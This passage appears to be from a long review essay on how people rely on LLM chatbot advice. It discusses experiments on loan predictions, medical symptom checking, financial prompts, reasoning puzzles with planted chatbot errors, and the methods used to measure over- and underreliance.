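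The RSR figures are rough as well. Each person had at most three chances to stand by a right answer against a wrong prediction, and some will have had none. In a yes/no task, one side of every disagreement is right, so the switch fraction across all pooled decisions must lie between RAIR and 1 − RSR. In the control group, the switch fraction is 0.31, which is below both bounds (0.35 and 0.43). This can happen when researchers average each person's own fraction, since someone with one relevant case then counts as much as someone with three. The shares calculated from agreement and accuracy avoid this problem. They differ in the same direction as RSR, but with a smaller gap between the dashboard and the LLM.

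It is also unclear whether participants could have recognised the model's errors. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, and the explanations described its reasoning without indicating whether it was sound. A low RSR in this experiment may partly reflect a lack of clues that the model was wrong.

Even so, the experiment gives designers good reason to worry. The LLM chat had all the advantages that He and colleagues had expected, including free-form questions and fuller answers, but it did not help people reject more wrong predictions, and they probably rejected fewer. A newer model than GPT-4 might flag an odd-looking prediction to the user, but if it were instructed only to explain predictions, it would also generate more fluent justifications for wrong ones.

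### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the model better than they did, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People typically believe they know how an everyday device such as a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. On this account, a participant asks GPT-4 why the model rejected an applicant, gets a clear answer, and concludes that the model is competent, even though a clear answer is little evidence that the prediction is right.

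Some of the evidence supports this. He and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants for the three most important facts about each applicant and comparing these with the facts that had driven the model's prediction. The LLM group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations, but rated the explanations about as clear, complete and useful as those groups did. Participants who found the explanations more useful tended to have a lower RSR (correlation −0.30).

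However, participants who did better on the test of understanding also had a lower RSR, with a correlation of the same size. They were more accurate overall and had a higher RAIR. So people who did understand which facts influenced the model's advice were no better at resisting its mistakes, which an illusion cannot explain. A simpler possibility is that people who learn how a model weighs the facts start to weigh them the same way, and so make the same errors.

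To test the illusion directly, researchers would have to ask participants to rate how well they understand the model, write out how it reaches a prediction, and then rate their understanding again. A sharp drop in the second rating would reveal the illusion. He et al. did not run this test, and they present the illusion as a potential cause rather than a finding.

Neither trust nor self-rated understanding differed significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats, and the paper concludes that its hypothesis about understanding has no support. Yet the abstract says that the conversational interface can bring about better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. This probably refers to the scripted chats' slightly higher scores on some ratings.

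### Less effort, and errors that nobody notices

Asking an LLM is appealing partly because it saves work. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured how much work it saves and what happens when the answer is wrong. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of cars. The right choice was the car with more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants looked up the figures with an ordinary search engine that returned links. Others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in sentences and could do the arithmetic.

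| | LLM tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choices, first four tasks | 95% | 92% |
| Right choices, fifth task | 47% | 93% |

The fifth task involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the 51 people in the LLM group, 24 (47%) happened to get accurate replies, often because they had put the question in their own words, and all of them chose correctly. The other 27 got a wrong reply, and they all missed the mistake and chose the wrong car without trying another query. At the end, the LLM group rated its tool at least as reliable as the search group rated the search engine, and considerably more pleasant to use. In a later experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted doubtful figures in the replies, which helped.

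Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately built a tool that could not converse, and it refused any question that referred to an earlier one, because they wanted to compare ready-made answers with links without the complication of dialogue. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that conversations of several turns can produce overreliance. People using the tool and people using the search engine also received different information, since the search engine led people to correct figures for the car that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The experiment shows that people accept a plausible answer without checking it, but it cannot show whether a conversation would have made them more or less careful. Current assistants can search the web and would be much less likely to get this figure wrong.

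In a more recent study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard. Both used the same simulated year of factory records. The managers worked through three tasks of increasing difficulty, the first of which was to find the day with the lowest energy consumption.

| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chat | Seconds, dashboard |
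|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

Chatbot users were faster and somewhat more accurate than dashboard users on the easy task, but they lost both advantages as the tasks became harder. Over all three tasks, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or time. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while chatbot users have to remember earlier replies or scroll back to them. The order of the tasks was fixed, so the dashboard group may also have caught up through practice.

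Managers found the chat less demanding throughout. This advantage roughly halved on the hard task but was still statistically significant, although the paper's discussion says it disappeared as the tasks became more complex. The chat did not produce better decisions on the hard task, but a company that asked its staff only how demanding they found each tool would still choose it.

This experiment provides little evidence about reliance itself, because it measured managers' intentions and did not include planted wrong replies to test who would act on them. Figliè and colleagues asked managers how likely they would be to act solely on the chatbot's or dashboard's output, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two. Managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify its output with another tool. The low scores on the hard task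 could have come from managers following bad answers from GPT-4o or asking it the wrong questions.

### Studies in which dialogue improved reliance

Rahman and colleagues also cite a study on the hopeful side. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built an assistant that debates with the user. They tested it on people who had themselves been admitted to a graduate programme and who now had to estimate other applicants' chances. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

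1. The person gives an estimate and says how much each aspect of the application, such as academic record or research ability, counts for or against the applicant.
2. A predictive model does the same.
3. An LLM picks out the aspects on which they disagree, asks the person for reasons, and presents the model's evidence.
4. The person and the model can each revise their view of any aspect, and with it their overall estimate.

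In a study that Ma and colleagues call exploratory, people who could discuss decisions with an AI assistant made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than people who used a conventional assistant that gave explanations but didn't allow discussion.

Other favourable results are less informative about reliance. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues in which most participants preferred the conversational system TalkToModel and performed better with it. Barbu and colleagues describe a study of 30 healthcare professionals who said that conversation helped them understand a diabetes prediction, but the study did not compare the chat with a dashboard offering the same explanations. According to a review they cite, such comparisons are scarce in research on conversational explanations.

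Dialogue helped in the admissions study but not in the loan study, which may be partly because of who asked the questions. GPT-4 in the loan study waited for questions, and about 40% of those it received were suggestions that participants could reuse. The admissions assistant questioned users and challenged their answers, which makes it much harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second scripted chat in the loan study also directed people back to their own reasons and did not improve their reliance, although it could not argue with them.

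The admissions assistant could also revise its prediction, so the advice was not the same in both groups. Suppose the model estimates an applicant's chance at 40% and the person correctly estimates it at 70%. If the model moves to 65% after the discussion and the person stays at 70%, the person appears to have handled the disagreement well, mainly because the advice improved. In the loan study, the prediction stayed wrong however well the participant argued. A designer may be happy with an assistant that learns from its user, and the decisions did improve, but that improvement is not evidence that dialogue helps people reject advice that remains wrong. An assistant that revises its predictions too easily would also abandon correct ones.

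Finally, Ma and colleagues chose cases that people and the model each got right only about 50 to 55% of the time. They expected deliberation to be unnecessary when either is very good at the task. When a model is wrong on nearly half the cases, making people more hesitant to follow it does little to lower their accuracy. In the loan study, the model was right more often than the participants, so a general hesitation to follow it would have lowered their accuracy.

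An experiment with four groups could separate the first two explanations. The assistant would either question the user or only answer questions, and it would be either able or unable to revise its recommendation. If questioning helps people reject wrong advice even when the assistant cannot revise it, the hopeful view of dialogue is right about at least that kind of conversation, though usually the user asks and the chatbot answers.

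## Checking whether people and chatbots exchange the right information

In the loan and admissions experiments, the AI already had the facts about each applicant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to supply the facts, often without knowing which ones matter, and then pick out the useful part of the reply. A developer who tests a model by giving it a complete written case does not test either step.

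*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and what a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### The Oxford trial

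Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when members of the public talk to a chatbot themselves. Their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was published in *Nature Medicine*. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night out at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

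Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before replying) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no user involved.

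| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition, user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right course of action, user's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

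The paper's abstract says the LLM users did no better than the control group, but they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a relevant condition in up to about 48% of control responses. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

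Some of the LLM replies in the trial were dangerous, and Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous. But the trial does not show that people chose worse care with an LLM than with a search engine.

The models' average of 94.9% is also somewhat inflated. One matching condition was enough, so a model that listed many conditions had an advantage over participants, who named 1.33 on average.

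### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out where the information was lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Users mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of the 16 transcripts, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other 9.

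These participants had the whole case in writing. People describing their own symptoms may leave out more, but they can also answer questions that a written case does not cover.

Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Similarly, the Swiss patient asked only whether visual disturbance was possible after his procedure. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examines missing context and leading questions in real health conversations, so these habits also occur outside paid studies.

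The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term from the user's message ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) that was not central to the case. In two others, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user provided more details. A model also gave one user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

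In the most alarming example, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important difference. Even without that detail, the symptoms could have meant meningitis, so the advice to lie down was wrong.

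Finally, users had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choices, two users seem to have treated the LLM like a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

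A few people handled the exchange well. One held back a piece of information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Another, whose scenario was renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached the right conclusion.

### How much was lost at each step

On average, the models' output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and in 68.6% of conversations with users, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost before a relevant condition reached the user, and at least 34 points afterwards. By this calculation, more than half of the loss came from users not taking up relevant conditions in the models' replies, and the rest from poor input and misreading.

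The 26-point loss reflects both facts that users left out and facts that models misread. Omissions were more common in the 30 transcripts, but the sample is too small to show how much of the loss each caused. Some of the loss may also come from the task, because the researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while a user may only have asked what to do. A model can also give different advice in conversation than when asked alone, as happened in an experiment on charitable donations.

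The other 34 points are underreliance only in the sense that good advice went unused. Users left out the relevant condition in about half or more of the conversations that mentioned one, but a mention is weaker than a recommendation, and the relevant condition often appeared beside wrong ones that sounded just as plausible. Many users probably failed to recognise the right suggestion rather than deciding against it. Bean and colleagues did not collect users' first answers, so nobody can calculate RAIR for the trial or tell which users had already thought of the condition.

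Designers would still probably gain most by getting users to take up the models' relevant suggestions. If users had reported everything, the models might have named a relevant condition in 94.9% of conversations. But if users still took up only half of these suggestions, at most 48% of conversations would have ended with a relevant condition, roughly the control group's level. If users had instead taken up every relevant suggestion without giving the models better information, the share would have reached 69%. The two improvements are probably linked, because a model with fuller information might also offer users fewer wrong alternatives to choose from.

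The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, at least 12 percentage points more often than their users did. Even a user who told the model every fact and always followed its advice would therefore often have gone to the wrong place for care. The paper does not report how often the models recommended the right course during conversations, so we cannot break down the gap between models and users in the same way.

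### Why simulated patients did not predict the results

Recruiting a thousand people is slow, and developers often use cheaper substitutes. Bean and colleagues tried two. For the first, they scored the models on 236 benchmark questions about the medical conditions in the scenarios. The benchmark was based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

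They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to use everyday language, and had it consult each of the three models. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

Simulated users mostly did not struggle with the same scenarios as real users. If they had, the simulation could still have been useful even though its scores were too high. Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting real users' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for real users. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, depending on the model, and for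 naming conditions they were all zero or slightly negative. With only ten scenarios per model, these slopes are imprecise, but their intervals all exclude values close to 1.

One reason is that copies of GPT-4o hardly differ from one another, unlike people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. Another reason is probably that GPT-4o cannot ignore its medical knowledge when told to. It is likely to mention the telling symptom and to recognise the right diagnosis when it appears, both of which real users found difficult. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several studies with a similar pattern, in which simulated participants answer more accurately than people and simulated pupils know too much.

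Simulated users are also more agreeable than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they write longer and tidier messages, give more positive feedback and are more easily satisfied, all of which can make a chatbot look better than it is. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* also cites some evidence in favour of simulation, from work by Kirk and colleagues in which effects had similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins. A developer can reasonably use simulated patients to find faults before a trial, but should not use them to estimate how many people will make the right decision.

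### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are all long out of date, but a more knowledgeable model might not have changed the result much, because these models, working alone, already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. To improve the result substantially, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its advice easier to use.

No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with current models. The closest is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's trial listing, participants read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess and then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Researchers could use those first guesses to calculate RAIR and RSR, but the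 university does not appear to have published the results.

The evidence about the information users give is better. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses included the one a clinician had given, according to the 1,228 users who reported one. It was 78% for the versions that asked standard medical questions and 72% for those that devised their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

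In the Oxford trial, 34.5% was the accuracy of users' final answers. Breda and colleagues treat it as the AI's accuracy when they contrast the trial with their own results, and they attribute the fall from 94.9% largely to what laypeople told the AI. The comparable figure for the models' suggestions is 69%, which is not far below SymptomAI's, though the two studies used different cases and scoring rules. Breda and colleagues' experiment shows that asking questions improves the advice, but it does not show that people become better at using it, because they did not measure whether users believed the diagnosis or acted on it.

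Google researchers also tested structured questioning in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. People who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a structured assistant more often felt ready and confident about what to ask than people who used a minimally prompted chatbot. Participants gave these ratings right after the conversation, so the trial has the same limitation.

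Newer products can also give bad advice when they have the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health assistant, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, under 16 sets of conditions. In 52% of emergencies, the assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough. When relatives or friends played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. No real users took part, and a fixed test format may give different results from an ordinary chat. Still, a worried person might well repeat a relative's reassurance to a chatbot, and irrelevant details like this can evidently do harm, just as missing information can.

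People with medical training seem to have much less trouble. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Students with an LLM gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. They probably knew which findings to report and could judge the LLM's suggestions, though the trial did not test this explanation.

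The evidence so far suggests that assistants that ask questions have narrowed the first part of the gap. Nobody seems to have shown that the second part, between what the assistant suggests and what laypeople do with it, has narrowed.

### How the wording of a financial question changes the advice

Money questions show the effect of input more clearly, because researchers can calculate what following the advice would be worth. Choukhmane, Lin and colleagues did this in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). Of the people they surveyed, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

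In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey describes a study in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave these requests to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated people who followed the replies from age 22 to 89 and asked again as their circumstances changed. For comparison, the researchers wrote academic prompts that stated the person's age, job status, income and savings, and assumptions about matters such as taxes and retirement.

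Ordinary prompts were far less detailed. One person asked only where to invest $50 at first and $25 a month after that. The models still gave mostly sound advice, which was to save steadily, invest in diversified funds and take less risk with age. Their advice was weaker when circumstances changed. For example, they told people who had lost a job to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings. The academic prompts improved the advice, though the models still did too little to rebalance investments.

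Differences in wording led to differences in wealth over a lifetime. Women who followed the advice given to women would have had about $50,000, or 4%, less at age 60 than if they had followed the advice given to men. The gap between people with low and high financial literacy was about the same size. People who had never used AI for financial advice would have had almost $100,000, or 6%, less than those who had.

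About two thirds of the gap between men and women, roughly $33,000 of the $50,000, came from how they wrote their prompts. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto". The remaining third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender.

Advice that leads to less wealth at 60 is not always worse. Part of the difference arose because the model recommended more shares to men, which carries more risk, and a cautious person might reasonably prefer a portfolio with fewer shares. The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the model's advice exactly and never asks a follow-up question within a conversation. It therefore measures how the question shapes the advice, but not how much of it people would follow.

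### Scoring a conversation in three parts

A test that covers the whole exchange needs real users and a record of everything they and the assistant wrote. It can run as follows:

1. Before the test, experts list the facts on which the right answer to each case depends.
2. People from the intended audience make a two-stage decision, consulting the assistant in their own words. If the cases are invented, the experimenter should prevent participants from pasting them into the chat.
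3. The experimenter saves the complete transcript, including failed replies and anything the assistant looked up.
4. Coders who do not know the final answer score the information given and the advice produced. The experimenter then compares the advice with the final answer.

| Score | What to record | Likely remedy if it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | share of the listed facts that the user reported, in the first message and by the end | have the assistant ask more questions |
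| Advice produced | whether the advice was right for the case, and whether it was reasonable given what the user reported | fix the model if the advice was unreasonable; otherwise improve the questions |
| Advice adopted | whether the final answer followed the advice, counted separately for right and wrong advice | make right advice clearer and errors easier to notice |

When the advice is wrong, the experimenter can add the missing facts to the user's message and resend it to the model several times, because replies vary. If the advice becomes right, the missing facts probably caused the error. If it stays wrong, better questions will not help. Breda and colleagues instead asked clinicians whether each transcript contained enough information for an accurate diagnosis.

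Coding conversations requires written rules and at least two coders. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters assessed the LLMs' manner in twelve of the Oxford conversations, without knowing which model had replied or whether the participant had chosen correctly. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

Coders should also score each recommendation in a reply separately, because a user may follow one and ignore another, as the Swiss patient did.

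## Testing what people do when the chatbot is wrong

To measure how often people follow wrong advice, experimenters need many cases of it, but a good chatbot is rarely wrong. If a chatbot errs once in 50 answers, a test needs about 25,000 decisions to include 500 with wrong advice. Experimenters therefore often plant errors by arranging for the chatbot to be wrong on certain questions.

### How to plant an error

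Even with 25,000 decisions, a tester would struggle to interpret the results, because a model makes more mistakes on hard questions and for users who describe a problem badly. When someone gets wrong advice and then decides badly, the advice may have misled them, but the question may also have been harder or the person less careful. Randomly assigning who gets the wrong answer evens out these other differences.

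Natural errors also go out of date as newer models stop making them. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to reuse questions that LLMs with web search had answered badly in a public comparison. Newer models got most of them right, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves.

Researchers have produced believable errors in several ways. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to return a particular wrong answer with a short rationale. Yazan and colleagues sampled replies from GPT-4.1 until they had a right and a wrong one for each question, kept only replies with working links, and edited each pair to have a similar structure. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used GPT-4 to change details in correct text. In one LLM summary,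 for example, sneezing flushed out cells instead of the particulates described in the original article.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to stand by its errors if a participant objected. Ordinary chatbots often back down when challenged, so objecting is less likely to correct these planted errors than many natural ones.

The right answer must also be beyond dispute. One question in *The Decision to Verify* was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer key lists 2009, for France, and the planted error was 2000, for Estonia. But sources disagree, and the answer depends on what counts as recognition. Participants did worst on this question, and some who chose 2000 had a defensible reason.

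Planted errors show what people do when advice is wrong, but not whether they are better off with the assistant overall. That also depends on how often the real assistant errs and how much its correct answers help, so measuring it requires a comparison group without the assistant and a realistic error rate.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

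In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with a GPT-4o chat window that they could open or ignore. For each puzzle, a random draw determined whether GPT-4o would give the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants with the chat window could also ask it anything else.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
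| Followed the advice, if they opened the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they opened it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less of it.

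The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, about half of those with a wrong AI. Over all puzzles with a wrong AI, people opened the chat and followed it 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). People who opened the chat trusted AI more than those who didn't, and may have been stuck, so the share following the advice could have been quite different if everyone had seen it.

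Some people who followed the wrong advice would have been wrong without it, because the planted error was the answer that many people reach by themselves. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so nobody can calculate RSR. The comparison with the group that had no AI gives a better idea of the harm, because people were assigned to the groups at random. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If the whole loss occurred on puzzles where people opened the chat, accuracy on those puzzles fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases in which people followed wrong advice, they would have been right without it, and in the rest they would probably have been wrong anyway.

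This estimate assumes that an unopened chat window has no effect. The second experiment supports that, because people who used the chat at most once scored about the same as people without AI.

Accuracy rose by 25.2 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If those effects held, access to an AI would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. An AI that was right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy by about 23 points. People might check a more reliable assistant less and lose more from each error, but even if they answered wrongly every time the AI did, the average gain would still be about 22 points.

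A good chatbot therefore helps on balance with puzzles like these, but the same may not be true in medicine, where one missed stroke can outweigh many correct answers about headaches.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the others unlimited time. Everyone could use the chat on all but one randomly placed puzzle, where the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

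People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). They followed right advice less often with the limit (67.4% compared with 80.3%), but the analysis found no reliable difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong advice. Among people who rejected a wrong answer, those with the time limit were less likely to find the right one.

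Across the three experiments, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with an accurate AI, although according to the paper's abstract, accurate AI reduced the harm from time pressure. People who often used an accurate AI did lose fewer points, and they scored far higher under the limit (71.3%) than people working alone. But they chose how often to use it, so this comparison was not randomised.

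The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested a reward combined with feedback. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, if they opened the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, if they opened the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
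| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with a right AI | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with a wrong AI | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Without the reward and feedback, people who opened the chat followed right advice only 1.1 times as often as wrong advice. With them, the ratio rose to 1.6, so people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice.

A wrong AI still lowered accuracy substantially, by about 12 points without the reward and feedback and about 19 points with them. The difference between these drops may be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign in the data that the reward and feedback protected people from bad advice. People who received them did better with a wrong AI mainly because they did better overall.

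Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with feedback, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Feedback is the more likely reason people got better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, since they learned from it that the chatbot was often wrong. Unfortunately, people who ask a chatbot about a job or a symptom seldom find out within seconds whether the answer was right.

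### The dispute over "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call the behavior they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which a person uses a tool for a limited task, such as a calculator for a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The data fit these definitions only loosely. When people opened the chat and got wrong advice, they followed it 73.2% of the time across the three experiments, which the analysis counts as surrender. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which counts as offloading. But someone who studied the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing did not surrender as defined, and someone who ignored the chatbot did not offload anything.

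In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object that the phenomenon is not new. They point out that patients accept a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, which philosophers have long studied as epistemic deference, and they expect the same results if a confident human gave the same answers. They have a competing theory of AI and the mind to defend, but their objection is a good one because Shaw and Nave had no group with a human adviser. In a small study by Amiot and colleagues, however, people gave in more often to a supposed chatbot than to a supposed researcher, which suggests that the source may make some difference.

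*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) defends the distinction between surrender and offloading. It contrasts generative AI, which reduced how much mathematics students retained, with calculators and search engines, which made work faster without reducing retention. This is a reason to distinguish chatbots from calculators, but not from people, since a student who copies from a classmate also learns little.

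It is also unknown whether a chatbot's human-like manner contributes to surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

The term also sounds more damning than its inventors intend, since they accept that deferring to a better-informed system can be sensible. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". GPT-4o's advice failed that standard in all three experiments, whether one calls the cause surrender or deference.

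### Questions that people could decline to answer

A puzzle test records whether people are right or wrong, but outside the laboratory people can also admit they don't know and ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

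The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that an LLM would have to guess. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. In July 2026, the researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

In the first experiment, participants could send a question to the live model. About 10% of these requests failed, so the later experiments used stored replies. In the last three experiments, the researchers told half of the participants that they would earn 10 cents for a right answer, lose 10 cents for a wrong one and get nothing for declining.

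| Experiment | People | Advice | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | live, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | stored, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | stored, on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | stored, on request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | stored, always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

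With no money at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it, but they got only 9.2% of all questions right, compared with 27.5%. The advice must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped.

Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 30 and people got 28% of the questions right. With AI, average confidence was 76 and people got 10% right. The ratings were not probabilities, but people without AI clearly had a fair sense of how little they knew, while people with AI were overconfident.

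Many participants seem to have copied the replies. One of the 18 stored replies, a green turtle, was acceptable under the paper's own scoring rules, and another would have earned credit for anyone who typed only "white" for a uniform, though the paper describes all 18 as incorrect. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6% to 11%. In the three experiments that scored correctness, people with AI and no money at stake scored 7% to 10.5%.

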